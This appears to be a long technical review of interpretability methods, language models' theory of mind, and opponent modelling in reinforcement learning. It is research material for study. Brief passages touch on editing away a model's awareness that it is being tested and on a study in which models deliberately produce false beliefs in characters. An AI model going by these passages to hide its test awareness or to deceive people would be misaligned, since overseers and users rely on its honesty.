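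The "ant" direction might have contained a little of the answer "6", and then the swap would have skipped the reasoning. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, found this persuasive but could reproduce only part of it on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In that model, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The experiments on arithmetic and poetry failed. Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

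The lens has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no single-token name may not show up at all. The lens also doesn't show how the words fit together. A list containing "door", "locked" and "key" could come from a model that believes the door is locked, one that is considering whether it is, or one that is tracking another player's mistaken belief that it is. Researchers still have to look at what the model does to tell these cases apart.

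Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, a shared store whose contents are available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. They see close parallels with what the lens shows, but also differences. Recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The lens also shows around 25 active words at a time, many of them overlapping in meaning, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory.

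### Ablation, and what a failed edit shows

Steering can show that a representation can change an action, while ablation tests whether the action depends on that representation in ordinary runs. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage. This selective loss is good evidence that the two-step answers depended on the removed directions, especially since the researchers ran a control with random directions.

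A failed edit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It plainly used information about the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in this task as in the others. The swap failed in this task because the model could write Spanish without the edited representation.

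The effect of removing a representation also depends on the layer. Dehaene and Naccache describe a follow-up experiment in which a model reads a passage mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and is instructed to name either the country the passage implies or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from late workspace layers made the model less likely to output "France" under either instruction. Removing it from early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it roughly five times as likely to output "France" when instructed to name a different country. A researcher who tested only the first instruction would have missed this effect of the early representation.

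An edit can also remove too little. Nanda warns that ablating a lens direction removes only part of a concept, because the direction is an approximation. In Qwen, Nanda's team found directions that seemed to help the model recognise puns and other ambiguous sentences. When the team subtracted these directions at high strength, the model recognised such sentences less often, but ablating the directions had little effect. Either the ablation was incomplete or the stronger edit did some other damage, and these two results alone don't show which.

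If an edit fails to change a behaviour, that shows only that this edit, at this place and strength, had no effect on it. The failure is stronger evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the edited information if no plausible probe can still recover that information, as Harding recommends, and if the same edit changes another behaviour that should depend on it. The same caution applies to an edit that leaves an agent's moves in a grid world unchanged, or to one meant to remove a model's recognition that it is being tested.

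### Patching

Patching copies activations from one run into another, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the size of the change. For example, activations from a run with a locked door can be patched into a run where the door is open. If the agent then goes to fetch the key, the patched activations were enough to change its plan. If it doesn't, a later layer may be using the map to work out again whether the door is locked.

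Values from real runs can still form a combination that never occurs in one. Suppose two activations have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A patch that replaces only the first might produce the pair (1, −1). Each value is ordinary, but the pair is very unusual, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here, a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations in normal runs. D is about 1.0 for (1, 1) and about 4.5 for (1, −1). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score language models' answers, flags patches with D above 2. It treats a flagged patch as potentially misleading if it also has a substantial effect on the output.

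Many kinds of intervention commonly push a network's internal representations away from those it normally produces, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). These shifts can be harmless, but they can also activate circuits that play no part in normal runs, so that a patch produces the expected behaviour by a route the network doesn't ordinarily use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway, and a reply by Wu and colleagues disputing how common this is in practice. The paper also adds pathways to a model that have no effect on its normal behaviour, which gives researchers known cases for testing detection methods.

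### Comparison with a run in which the belief is true

The best way to check an edit is to compare the agent's behavior after the edit with its behavior when the belief's content is true. If a researcher edits the activations of an agent in front of an open door so that they encode "locked", the agent should go and look for the key, as it would if the door really were locked. If it merely stops moving, the edit may have damaged the agent rather than changed its belief.

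The comparison also shows how much of the effect the edit reproduces:

share = (edited − original) / (true − original)

Suppose the agent fetches the key first in 5 per cent of runs with an open door and 85 per cent with a locked one. If the edit raises the open-door figure from 5 to 65 per cent, it reproduces 60/80, or 0.75, of the effect of locking the door. The missing quarter may mean that the edit was incomplete or that the lock also affects the agent by other routes. A share well above 1 suggests that the edit was too strong. The locked-door runs alone show that the lock affects the agent's moves, but not which internal state is responsible, because changing the map changes everything the agent computes from it.

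Gurnee and colleagues ran a small experiment close to this design. The model had to repeat its last choice, A, if the outcome had made it happy, and switch to B if the outcome had made it sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two prompts, the model chose B on the happy prompt and A on the sad one.

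They also checked whether one edit correctly changed the answers to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce three correct answers about the same country. However, in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the predicted answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the lens before the edit. For a belief about an opponent, the equivalent test is whether the edited model makes the same moves as the unedited model makes in the same game against an opponent who really is of the implanted type.

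## Do language models use what they know of another agent's beliefs?

To decide whether to open a file, an agent needs to know what is in it, but to predict whether someone else will open it, the agent needs to know what that person thinks is in it. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether people can tell these two things apart. In a story from BigToM, a collection written for testing language models, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. The pitcher now contains almond milk, but Noor thinks it contains oat milk, and a model that reads the story must keep track of both. In a matching version, Noor sees the swap, so her belief about the milk is correct.

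*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind, but small changes to a test can make them fail. Many tests also cover only what a character thinks, so a model could pass them and still fail to use that belief when predicting what the character will do.

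### Finding other people's beliefs in the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained linear probes on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether the main character believed it. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

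They then steered these heads in the direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on false-belief questions but fell from 95 to 85 per cent on stories where the character saw the change. Random directions made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent. But the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent, so steering seems mostly to have changed which version it got wrong.

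In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Probes trained on shuffled labels to control for memorisation stayed at chance. Larger models encoded characters' beliefs better. The best probes reached about 80 per cent accuracy in Llama 2 13B and 60 per cent in Pythia 12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning for chat added up to 29 points in the 7B Llama model but very little in the 70B one.

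Probes decoded whether a statement was true much more easily than what characters believed, reaching 95 per cent accuracy even on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. But a probe could do well without tracking truth, because in both versions of Noor's story the true statement names the milk mentioned last. Shuffling the labels would not expose this shortcut, because it breaks the labels' link to the shortcut as well as to the truth. Decoding characters' beliefs was also less robust than decoding facts. Putting ten random tokens before the statement made the probes worse at decoding what Noor believed, even though the tokens were irrelevant to her belief.

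Both teams also had models predict what the character would do next. Without steering, Llama 2 70B answered 87 per cent of false-belief questions correctly but only 52 per cent of the matching action questions. Bortoletto and colleagues computed a steering vector from the belief questions alone, and adding it raised the action score to 80 per cent without lowering accuracy on stories where the character knew what had happened. This suggests that the model had information about the character's belief that it wasn't using to predict the action. But they computed the vector by subtracting activations after wrong answers from activations after right ones, so it may partly encode correctness in general. It also improved answers to control stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, as a general vector for correctness would.

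### How a model looks up what a character thinks

Probes don't show how a model gets from the story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains this in some detail for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The explanation depends on how attention selects earlier tokens, by matching a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one.

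Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup beside the ID for the coffee itself.
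3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the ID "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
4. The model uses "second drink" to find the matching word and brings back "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The best evidence for this comes from patching. Prakash and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a different story, whose correct answer was "tea", the first drink, and patched it into the original story, whose answer was "coffee". The characters and containers came in the opposite order in the two stories. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation contained the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. That answer is hard to explain otherwise,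 but the lookback account predicts it, because the patch carries over "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

A third mechanism, the *visibility lookback*, operates when the story includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model forms an ID for this relation, keeps one copy at that sentence and passes another to later tokens, which use it to retrieve information about Carla. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence or only the later tokens has no effect, but patching both changes the model's answer about what Bob believes is in the cup from "unknown" to the right drink. This makes sense if the lookup needs two matching copies. Prakash and colleagues think the lookup retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

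Prakash and colleagues used only stories for which the model answered correctly, so their account doesn't explain its mistakes. The characters in these stories also fill each container just once, so a character may not know what a container holds but can't be wrong about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, a benchmark in which characters can be wrong.

### Choosing between the belief and the fact

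Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model that knows both what someone believes and what is true gives the answer that the question asks for. They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and then asked for either the real colour or the one Anna believes. The researchers searched for a few directions in the activations that control the answer, meaning that swapping the activations' components along those directions between two runs also swaps the colours the model gives.

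At the colour words, the directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about the real cup, at 87 to 95 per cent of full strength. Steele and colleagues call this shared component a *value slot*. It determines which colour the model gives, but not whether the model treats that colour as Anna's belief or as fact.

A component called a *router* selects between belief and fact at the end of the question. To show this, researchers copied the component from a text about someone's belief about another object, such as a green hat, into the end of a neutral question about the cup. Models normally answer such questions with the real colour, red. After the edit, they answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, every time. They never answered "green", so the inserted component had selected Anna's point of view without carrying over the hat's colour.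 A separate router selects the facts, and using either router in place of the other produced at most 28 per cent of the effect.

The researchers also tested whether OLMo 2 7B normally relies on the belief router. Removing the router from ordinary runs cut the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size hardly changed it.

In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour words classified with perfect accuracy whether each came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about the real cup. However, editing the value slot changes both answers in the same way.

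These findings fit well with the lookback account. Steele and colleagues distinguish beliefs that the text states from beliefs that the model must infer from what a character saw. Changing what the character saw reversed an inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases and almost never affected a stated one, yet both kinds end up in the same slot. On their account, a lookback puts the inferred beliefs there. They also suspect that the router is close to the IDs that start a lookback, but they have not tested this. One test would be to insert the belief router and check whether attention at the last token moves from the word "red" to "blue". Prakash and colleagues did not settle the question, because they asked what characters believe without contrasting this with a question about the facts. The two accounts may describe parts of one mechanism, but nobody has shown that they do.

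Both accounts explain how a model answers questions about beliefs. Neither covers what the model does with the belief afterwards.

### Predicting what an unaware person will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested that next step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

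- Awareness: does Mary know about the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: she paid for them, so was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50. The first four models date from 2024, and a later version of the paper added GPT-5.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
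| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The models nearly always answered correctly that Mary was unaware, but often predicted that she would act as if she knew. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the awareness question raised its behaviour score from 67 to 97 per cent and its judgment score from 25 to 84. The same reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 90, but its judgment score only to 26. Asking models to think step by step helped less, partly because their reasoning could be long without addressing what the character knew.

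In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested three smaller models. They define the *explicit-to-applied gap* as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require using knowledge of those states. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the gap was 72 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 64 for gpt-oss-20b and 21 for Qwen2.5 7B.

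| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 28.9 → 63.2 | 26.2 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.4 | 50.7 → 62.0 | 74.0 → 85.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0 | 69.6 → 74.8 | 3.1 → 17.6 |

The researchers consider two explanations. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unprompted. To decide between these, the researchers also tried putting a solved example in the prompt and briefly training the model on a solved example. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, and they undid it before the next question. The example in the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66 per cent but lowered its judgment score from 26 to 14. Training alone raised the behaviour score to 37, and training plus the reminder raised it to 70.

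The quick recovery favours the second explanation for behaviour questions, at least in Llama. Saxena and colleagues add that recovery doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge, since the help may have supplied some of it. Information about mental states also doesn't always help. On DynToM, a test about how mental states change over five scenes, the team gave the models a correct table of what the characters believed, felt and intended in each scene. Llama still got only 22 per cent right, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes a similar failure in simulated conversations, where GPT-4o-mini often chose unsuitable actions even when told the characters' beliefs.

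The gap isn't universal either. On OpenToM, which asks about characters' attitudes and about what follows from the events they know of, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. Tests differ widely in which questions they count as "applied", so a single figure for the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

### Is the model ignoring the belief or answering another question?

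A model that predicts that Mary will report the mould may still represent her as unaware of it. Developers train chat models to be helpful and cautious, so the model may give the answer that would be best for everyone. It may also label her purchase unreasonable because buying mouldy food is bad. If so, its low score reflects a moral or helpful default and shows little about whether it can use Mary's belief.

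SimpleToM can't easily distinguish using beliefs from a fixed preference for one answer, because every character in it is unaware. The right answers are always the uninformed action and "reasonable". A model that always preferred the cautious answer would score zero, and one with the opposite habit would score 100, without considering what the character knows. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on judgment, so gpt-oss-20b's score of 3 per cent must reflect a strong preference for "not reasonable". The scores also vary with how researchers collect the answers, more than they should if they measured a stable ability to use beliefs. Qwen2.5 7B scored 23 per cent on judgment when Gu and colleagues asked for the letter of an option, and 74 per cent when Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' full texts.

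The recoveries have the same problem, because a solved example shows the model both how to use a belief and that the uninformed action is the right answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects.

Still, a moral default can't explain everything. Reminding a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould changed many predictions, even though the mould was just as harmful. Models also predicted behaviour best in stories about healthcare products, where a protective default should have caused the most errors. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox and doesn't know that it contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o made two kinds of error in its reasoning about this story. It was wrong about what the neighbour knows, reasoning that the neighbour would keep away on "knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there. It also gave advice instead of a prediction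 when it added that keeping away was safer.

Zhu and colleagues' results for older models on BigToM offer a better test, because each story has one version in which the character sees the change and one in which she doesn't. A model with a fixed default gives the same answer to both. The table shows how often models gave the answer that fits a character who saw the change, counting every wrong answer as a choice of the other option.

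| Model | Belief: she saw | Belief: she didn't | Action: she saw | Action: she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 31% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 88% | 25% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 2% | 98% | 19% |

Whether the character saw the change made a difference of 50 percentage points to GPT-3.5's reports of the character's belief, but only 16 to its predictions of the character's action. Percentages somewhat understate the effect on action, because GPT-3.5 had a strong default towards the action of an informed character, which left less room for the percentage to move. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), allow for this. On that scale the differences are 2.3 for belief and 2.0 for action, so what the character saw affected GPT-3.5's action predictions almost as much as its belief reports. The differences are 3.1 and 2.4 for Claude 2, and roughly 8.5 and 5.3 for GPT-4.

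So the objection is partly right. These models used the character's knowledge to predict her action, though less than they used it to report her belief, and a default caused many of the errors. But the default may not be a moral one, because a model that reasons from the facts available to it would make the same errors. Stories like Noor's also have little moral content, although a conscientious barista would want to correct the order.

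Stories in which the informed action differs from the virtuous one could separate these explanations. Suppose a customer in a charity shop tries on a jacket that is too small for her, unaware that someone has left £500 in the lining. A model that uses her belief should predict that she puts the jacket back. A model that attributes its own knowledge to her might predict that she buys the jacket anyway to get the money, and one with a moral default might predict that she hands the money to the staff.

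The objection is strongest for the judgment questions, since "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Did she have good reason?" or "Was it a good thing to do?" It is weaker for the behaviour questions, which plainly ask what Mary will do.

### Acting to change what someone believes

In all these tests the model only observes. It could predict Mary's behaviour by recalling what people usually do in similar stories, without reasoning about how her beliefs cause it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this *associative* theory of mind. It contrasts this with *planning* theory of mind, in which an agent uses its understanding of how mental states cause behaviour to change what others think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind*, tested for the planning kind with a persuasion task. People and OpenAI's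 o1-preview had to work out someone's beliefs and desires in order to change what that person did. People did better by 11 per cent. But a fluent speaker may persuade people without working out what they believe, so success at persuasion does not by itself show planning theory of mind.

A study from June 2026 avoids this by removing the conversation. Prolific (2026), a company that recruits research participants, describes the study, a collaboration with the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a team at Google. The model receives a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with, and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters into rooms. For instance, to make Anna wrongly believe that a ball is in a box, it might put the ball there while she watches, send her out and then move the ball.

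The researchers tested a group of people and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the Claude 4 series, on 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to outperform the people, though its performance varied more from one context to another. Success on these tasks is better evidence that a model uses what it knows of others' beliefs than a correct answer about a story, because the model must work out what each possible action would lead the characters to believe and choose accordingly.

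All the models were better at producing true beliefs in a character than false ones, which the researchers regard as a good sign for alignment. The difference may only mean that false beliefs are harder to produce. Anna gets a true belief if she sees where the ball is, but a false one requires the model to move the ball after she leaves. The people in the study showed the same pattern, and nothing suggests they were reluctant to deceive imaginary characters.

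GPT-5 succeeded here but scored 64 per cent on SimpleToM's behaviour questions, which look easier. The scores aren't directly comparable, but a difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. The planning instructions specify the beliefs that matter, while the story about Mary doesn't mention what she knows, so the model has to infer that her knowledge determines what she will do. This would also explain why reminders help. If this is right, these models could use another agent's belief when something drew attention to it, but often failed to consider it otherwise.

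## When does it help a reinforcement-learning agent to model its opponent?

A language model may overlook what another party believes unless something draws attention to it. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents can guard against this by making an estimate of the opponent a permanent input to the agent's choice. *Opponent modelling* means inferring another agent's type, strategy, goals or next move and using the result to choose one's own action. In the usual design, an *encoder* network turns the history into a list of numbers z, and a *policy* network takes z together with the current observation o:

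z(t) = encoder(everything observed and done up to time t)

action(t) is drawn from π(a | o(t), z(t))

Researchers usually train the encoder to predict something about the opponent and train the policy to earn reward. The policy receives the encoder's estimate but can still learn to ignore it.

### Building the estimate in

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method, Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers the other player's goal with its own policy rather than a separate encoder. The policy takes the agent's goal and an estimate of the other player's goal as inputs. To form the estimate, the agent runs the policy from the other player's position and adjusts the estimated goal until the policy makes the other player's observed moves likely. This works best when the other player acts as the agent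 would in its place.

In one game used to test Self Other-Modeling, two partners collected coins of three colours. Each had a secret colour, and both gained from coins of either secret colour but lost from coins of the third. Self Other-Modeling agents, which estimate their partner's goal, collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third. Agents that didn't estimate goals collected the two equally often. Some of these agents predicted which of five moves their partner would make next with about 50 per cent accuracy, but predicting a move doesn't require knowing the partner's colour, so they may have lacked the belief they needed. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, Self Other-Modeling agents won 75 to 80 per cent of the time against the other designs, but lost clearly to an agent that was given its opponent's true goal.

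*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on the behaviour of other agents in grid worlds. One part summarises an agent's past episodes, a second summarises the current episode, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. After training, the network's predictions reflected that agents can have false beliefs about where objects are. The network models other agents but has no policy for choosing moves of its own.

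Later designs differ mainly in what the encoder learns to predict. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that the right target depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the opponent's next move, while chess requires looking further ahead. Their agent, MIX, has four encoders, which predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. Another component, trained with the policy, weights the four encoders.

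Tests of MIX covered a simplified poker game, a predator-prey chase, a foraging game and a football scenario. MIX matched or beat three earlier designs in most settings. One of those designs, which predicts future states, did well at foraging but scored below an agent with no opponent model in one version of the chase. Differences between designs generally grew as the opponents became more varied. This makes sense because there is little to infer about opponents that all play alike.

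A linear probe could also identify the opponent from the embedding that MIX had trained only to predict its own reward. The probe did better on this embedding than on an untrained encoder's output, so training had added information about the opponent. These results don't show that the policy used the opponent's identity.

### Agents that get no opponent model

An agent with a memory may learn to model its opponent without a dedicated module. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The agents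 played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, with no label identifying the type of opponent.

Agents trained against the fixed strategies learned, within a 100-round game, how to play against the one they faced. Their recurrent state must therefore have held information that distinguished opponents, though this could have been a record of which replies were working rather than a description of the opponent. One of the two training methods taught the network to predict the other player's moves, which is close to building in an opponent model. Agents also adapted under the other method, which taught the network only to choose good moves and estimate its own future reward.

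A network can model its opponent without memory if its input includes the history of play. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian Rummy, giving it the opponent's discards and visible picks at every turn. A linear probe recovered information about the opponent's hidden hand. Before reinforcement learning, Mohan had trained the network to imitate a program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards, so some of this information may have come from imitation.

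### When the estimate pays

Since agents can form these estimates on their own, a built-in opponent model is worth adding only if it helps enough. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested when this is the case in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026. Two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid with walls. Each item is worth 1 to the player who reaches it first, or half to each if both arrive together. Players can't see through walls, and they can see only 2 cells in any direction in thick fog or 5 in thin fog.

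The opponent model takes up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably going. After each training game, the food the opponent actually reached is used as the correct answer for the moves leading up to it. The heatmap is an extra input to the network that chooses moves. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model on recorded games first. Without this, the early heatmaps were noise, and the move-choosing network learned to ignore them and did not recover.

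The researchers trained every agent against a greedy opponent that goes for the nearest food. They then tested the agents against that opponent, one that picks food at random, and a tracker. The tracker sees the whole map and, of the food it can reach before the agent, goes for the item nearest the agent. The table gives each agent's advantage, in items of food per game, over the same network without a heatmap. These results are for a map with seven widely spaced items, where equal players would get 3.5 each. For the last column, the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros during play.

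| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random choice | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random choice | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Modelling the opponent helped against the two opponents that were only looking for food, but brought no reliable gain against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a food-seeker's destination is new information to the agent, whereas the tracker's plans depend on where the agent is going, which the agent already knows. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the small gain against the tracker in thick fog is well within the variation between runs.

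Blanking the heatmap removed the advantage in five of the six cases, so the policy relied on this input. But training included no all-zero heatmaps, so blanking may also have disrupted the network in other ways. A fairer test would supply a normal heatmap that points to the wrong food and check whether the agent moves as if the opponent were going there.

There was also little to gain on a second map, where five items lay close together. Wherever the ordinary agent trained successfully, the advantage was at most 0.23. An agent that loses a race for one item can quickly get another, so knowing the opponent's destination rarely changes the best move.

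The results in the table come from agents trained on the actual rewards of three consecutive steps. Training on one step at a time relies more on the network's own estimates, and ordinary agents often learned badly with it. On the sparse map in thin fog, they ended training with 37 to 46 per cent of an equal share of the food. Agents with an opponent model did 1.50 items better against the greedy opponent, and still did 0.84 better with the heatmap blanked. Much of the benefit in one-step training therefore came from more stable training rather than from the agent's beliefs about its opponent during play.

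It is unclear whether the benefit came from modelling the opponent. The heatmap summarises past observations, which the ordinary agent doesn't receive, so it also serves as a memory. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the heatmap's advantage against the greedy opponent, averaged over both training methods, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues likewise compared their recurrent encoders with an agent that had no memory. Raileanu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their agents without an opponent model were also recurrent, and Self Other-Modeling still beat them. Testing a recurrent agent without an opponent model in the foggy foraging game would show how much a dedicated model adds there.

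### What a wrong belief costs

In these experiments the opponents followed fixed rules, so an estimate that was accurate early on stayed accurate. Matching pennies shows what can happen when an opponent changes. Both players choose heads or tails, and the agent gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't. If the agent plays heads with probability x and the opponent with probability q, the agent's expected payoff per round is

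V = (2x − 1)(2q − 1)

Against an opponent that plays heads 70 per cent of the time, always playing heads earns 0.4 a round. An even mix of heads and tails earns 0 against any opponent. If the opponent shifts to 20 per cent heads and the agent doesn't notice, always playing heads earns −0.6. Always playing tails, the best response, would now earn 0.6, so the outdated belief reduces the agent's payoff by 1.2 a round.

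The agent can reduce its risk by playing "always heads" in a randomly chosen fraction w of rounds and the even mix in the rest. Its expected payoff is then w(2q − 1).

| Share w | Opponent plays 70% heads | Opponent plays 20% heads | Opponent always plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The gain and the possible loss both grow in proportion to w. If the opponent has shifted to 20 per cent heads with probability s, the expected payoff is w(0.4 − s). An agent that trusts its estimate of s should use w = 1 when s is below 0.4 and w = 0 when it is above. A value of w between 0 and 1 makes sense when the agent doesn't trust its estimate and wants to limit its possible loss.

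McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below what the agent could guarantee. In matching pennies the guarantee is 0, so w can be at most ε. Their algorithm adjusts ε after each round t:

new ε = old ε + 1/(t + 1) + (expected payoff of the strategy just used − guaranteed payoff)

The paper uses 1/(t + 1) for a game where a player can lose at most 1. Starting from ε = 1, if the model recommends heads and the opponent plays tails, the agent loses 1 and ε falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, ε then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The expected loss over 100 rounds is about 5.2, compared with 100 for an agent that keeps playing heads. If the model is right, the winnings raise ε and the agent can follow the model more closely.

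McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Fifteen scored significantly better and none significantly worse. The one program that always played safe, by choosing at random, came 20th out of 25.

Some games let an agent exploit an opponent without risking its own guaranteed payoff. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) credits Ganzfried and Sandholm with working out when this is possible.

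An agent can safely use a model of its opponent to win more when the opponent makes mistakes that lose even against safe play, because the agent can then risk what it has won. In matching pennies, the opponent can't make such mistakes, because an agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. An agent that starts with this strategy therefore never has any expected winnings to risk.

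### When the opponent controls the evidence

A hostile opponent can choose its moves for their effect on the agent's beliefs. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of "being taught and exploited" in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*. Suppose an opponent plays heads 70 per cent of the time for 100 rounds, giving the agent about 40 points, and then plays tails in a single round worth 50. The agent's belief fits all the evidence, but the opponent chose that evidence and ends up with more points. The opponent gains most from such teaching when the early rounds have low stakes and a later one has high stakes.

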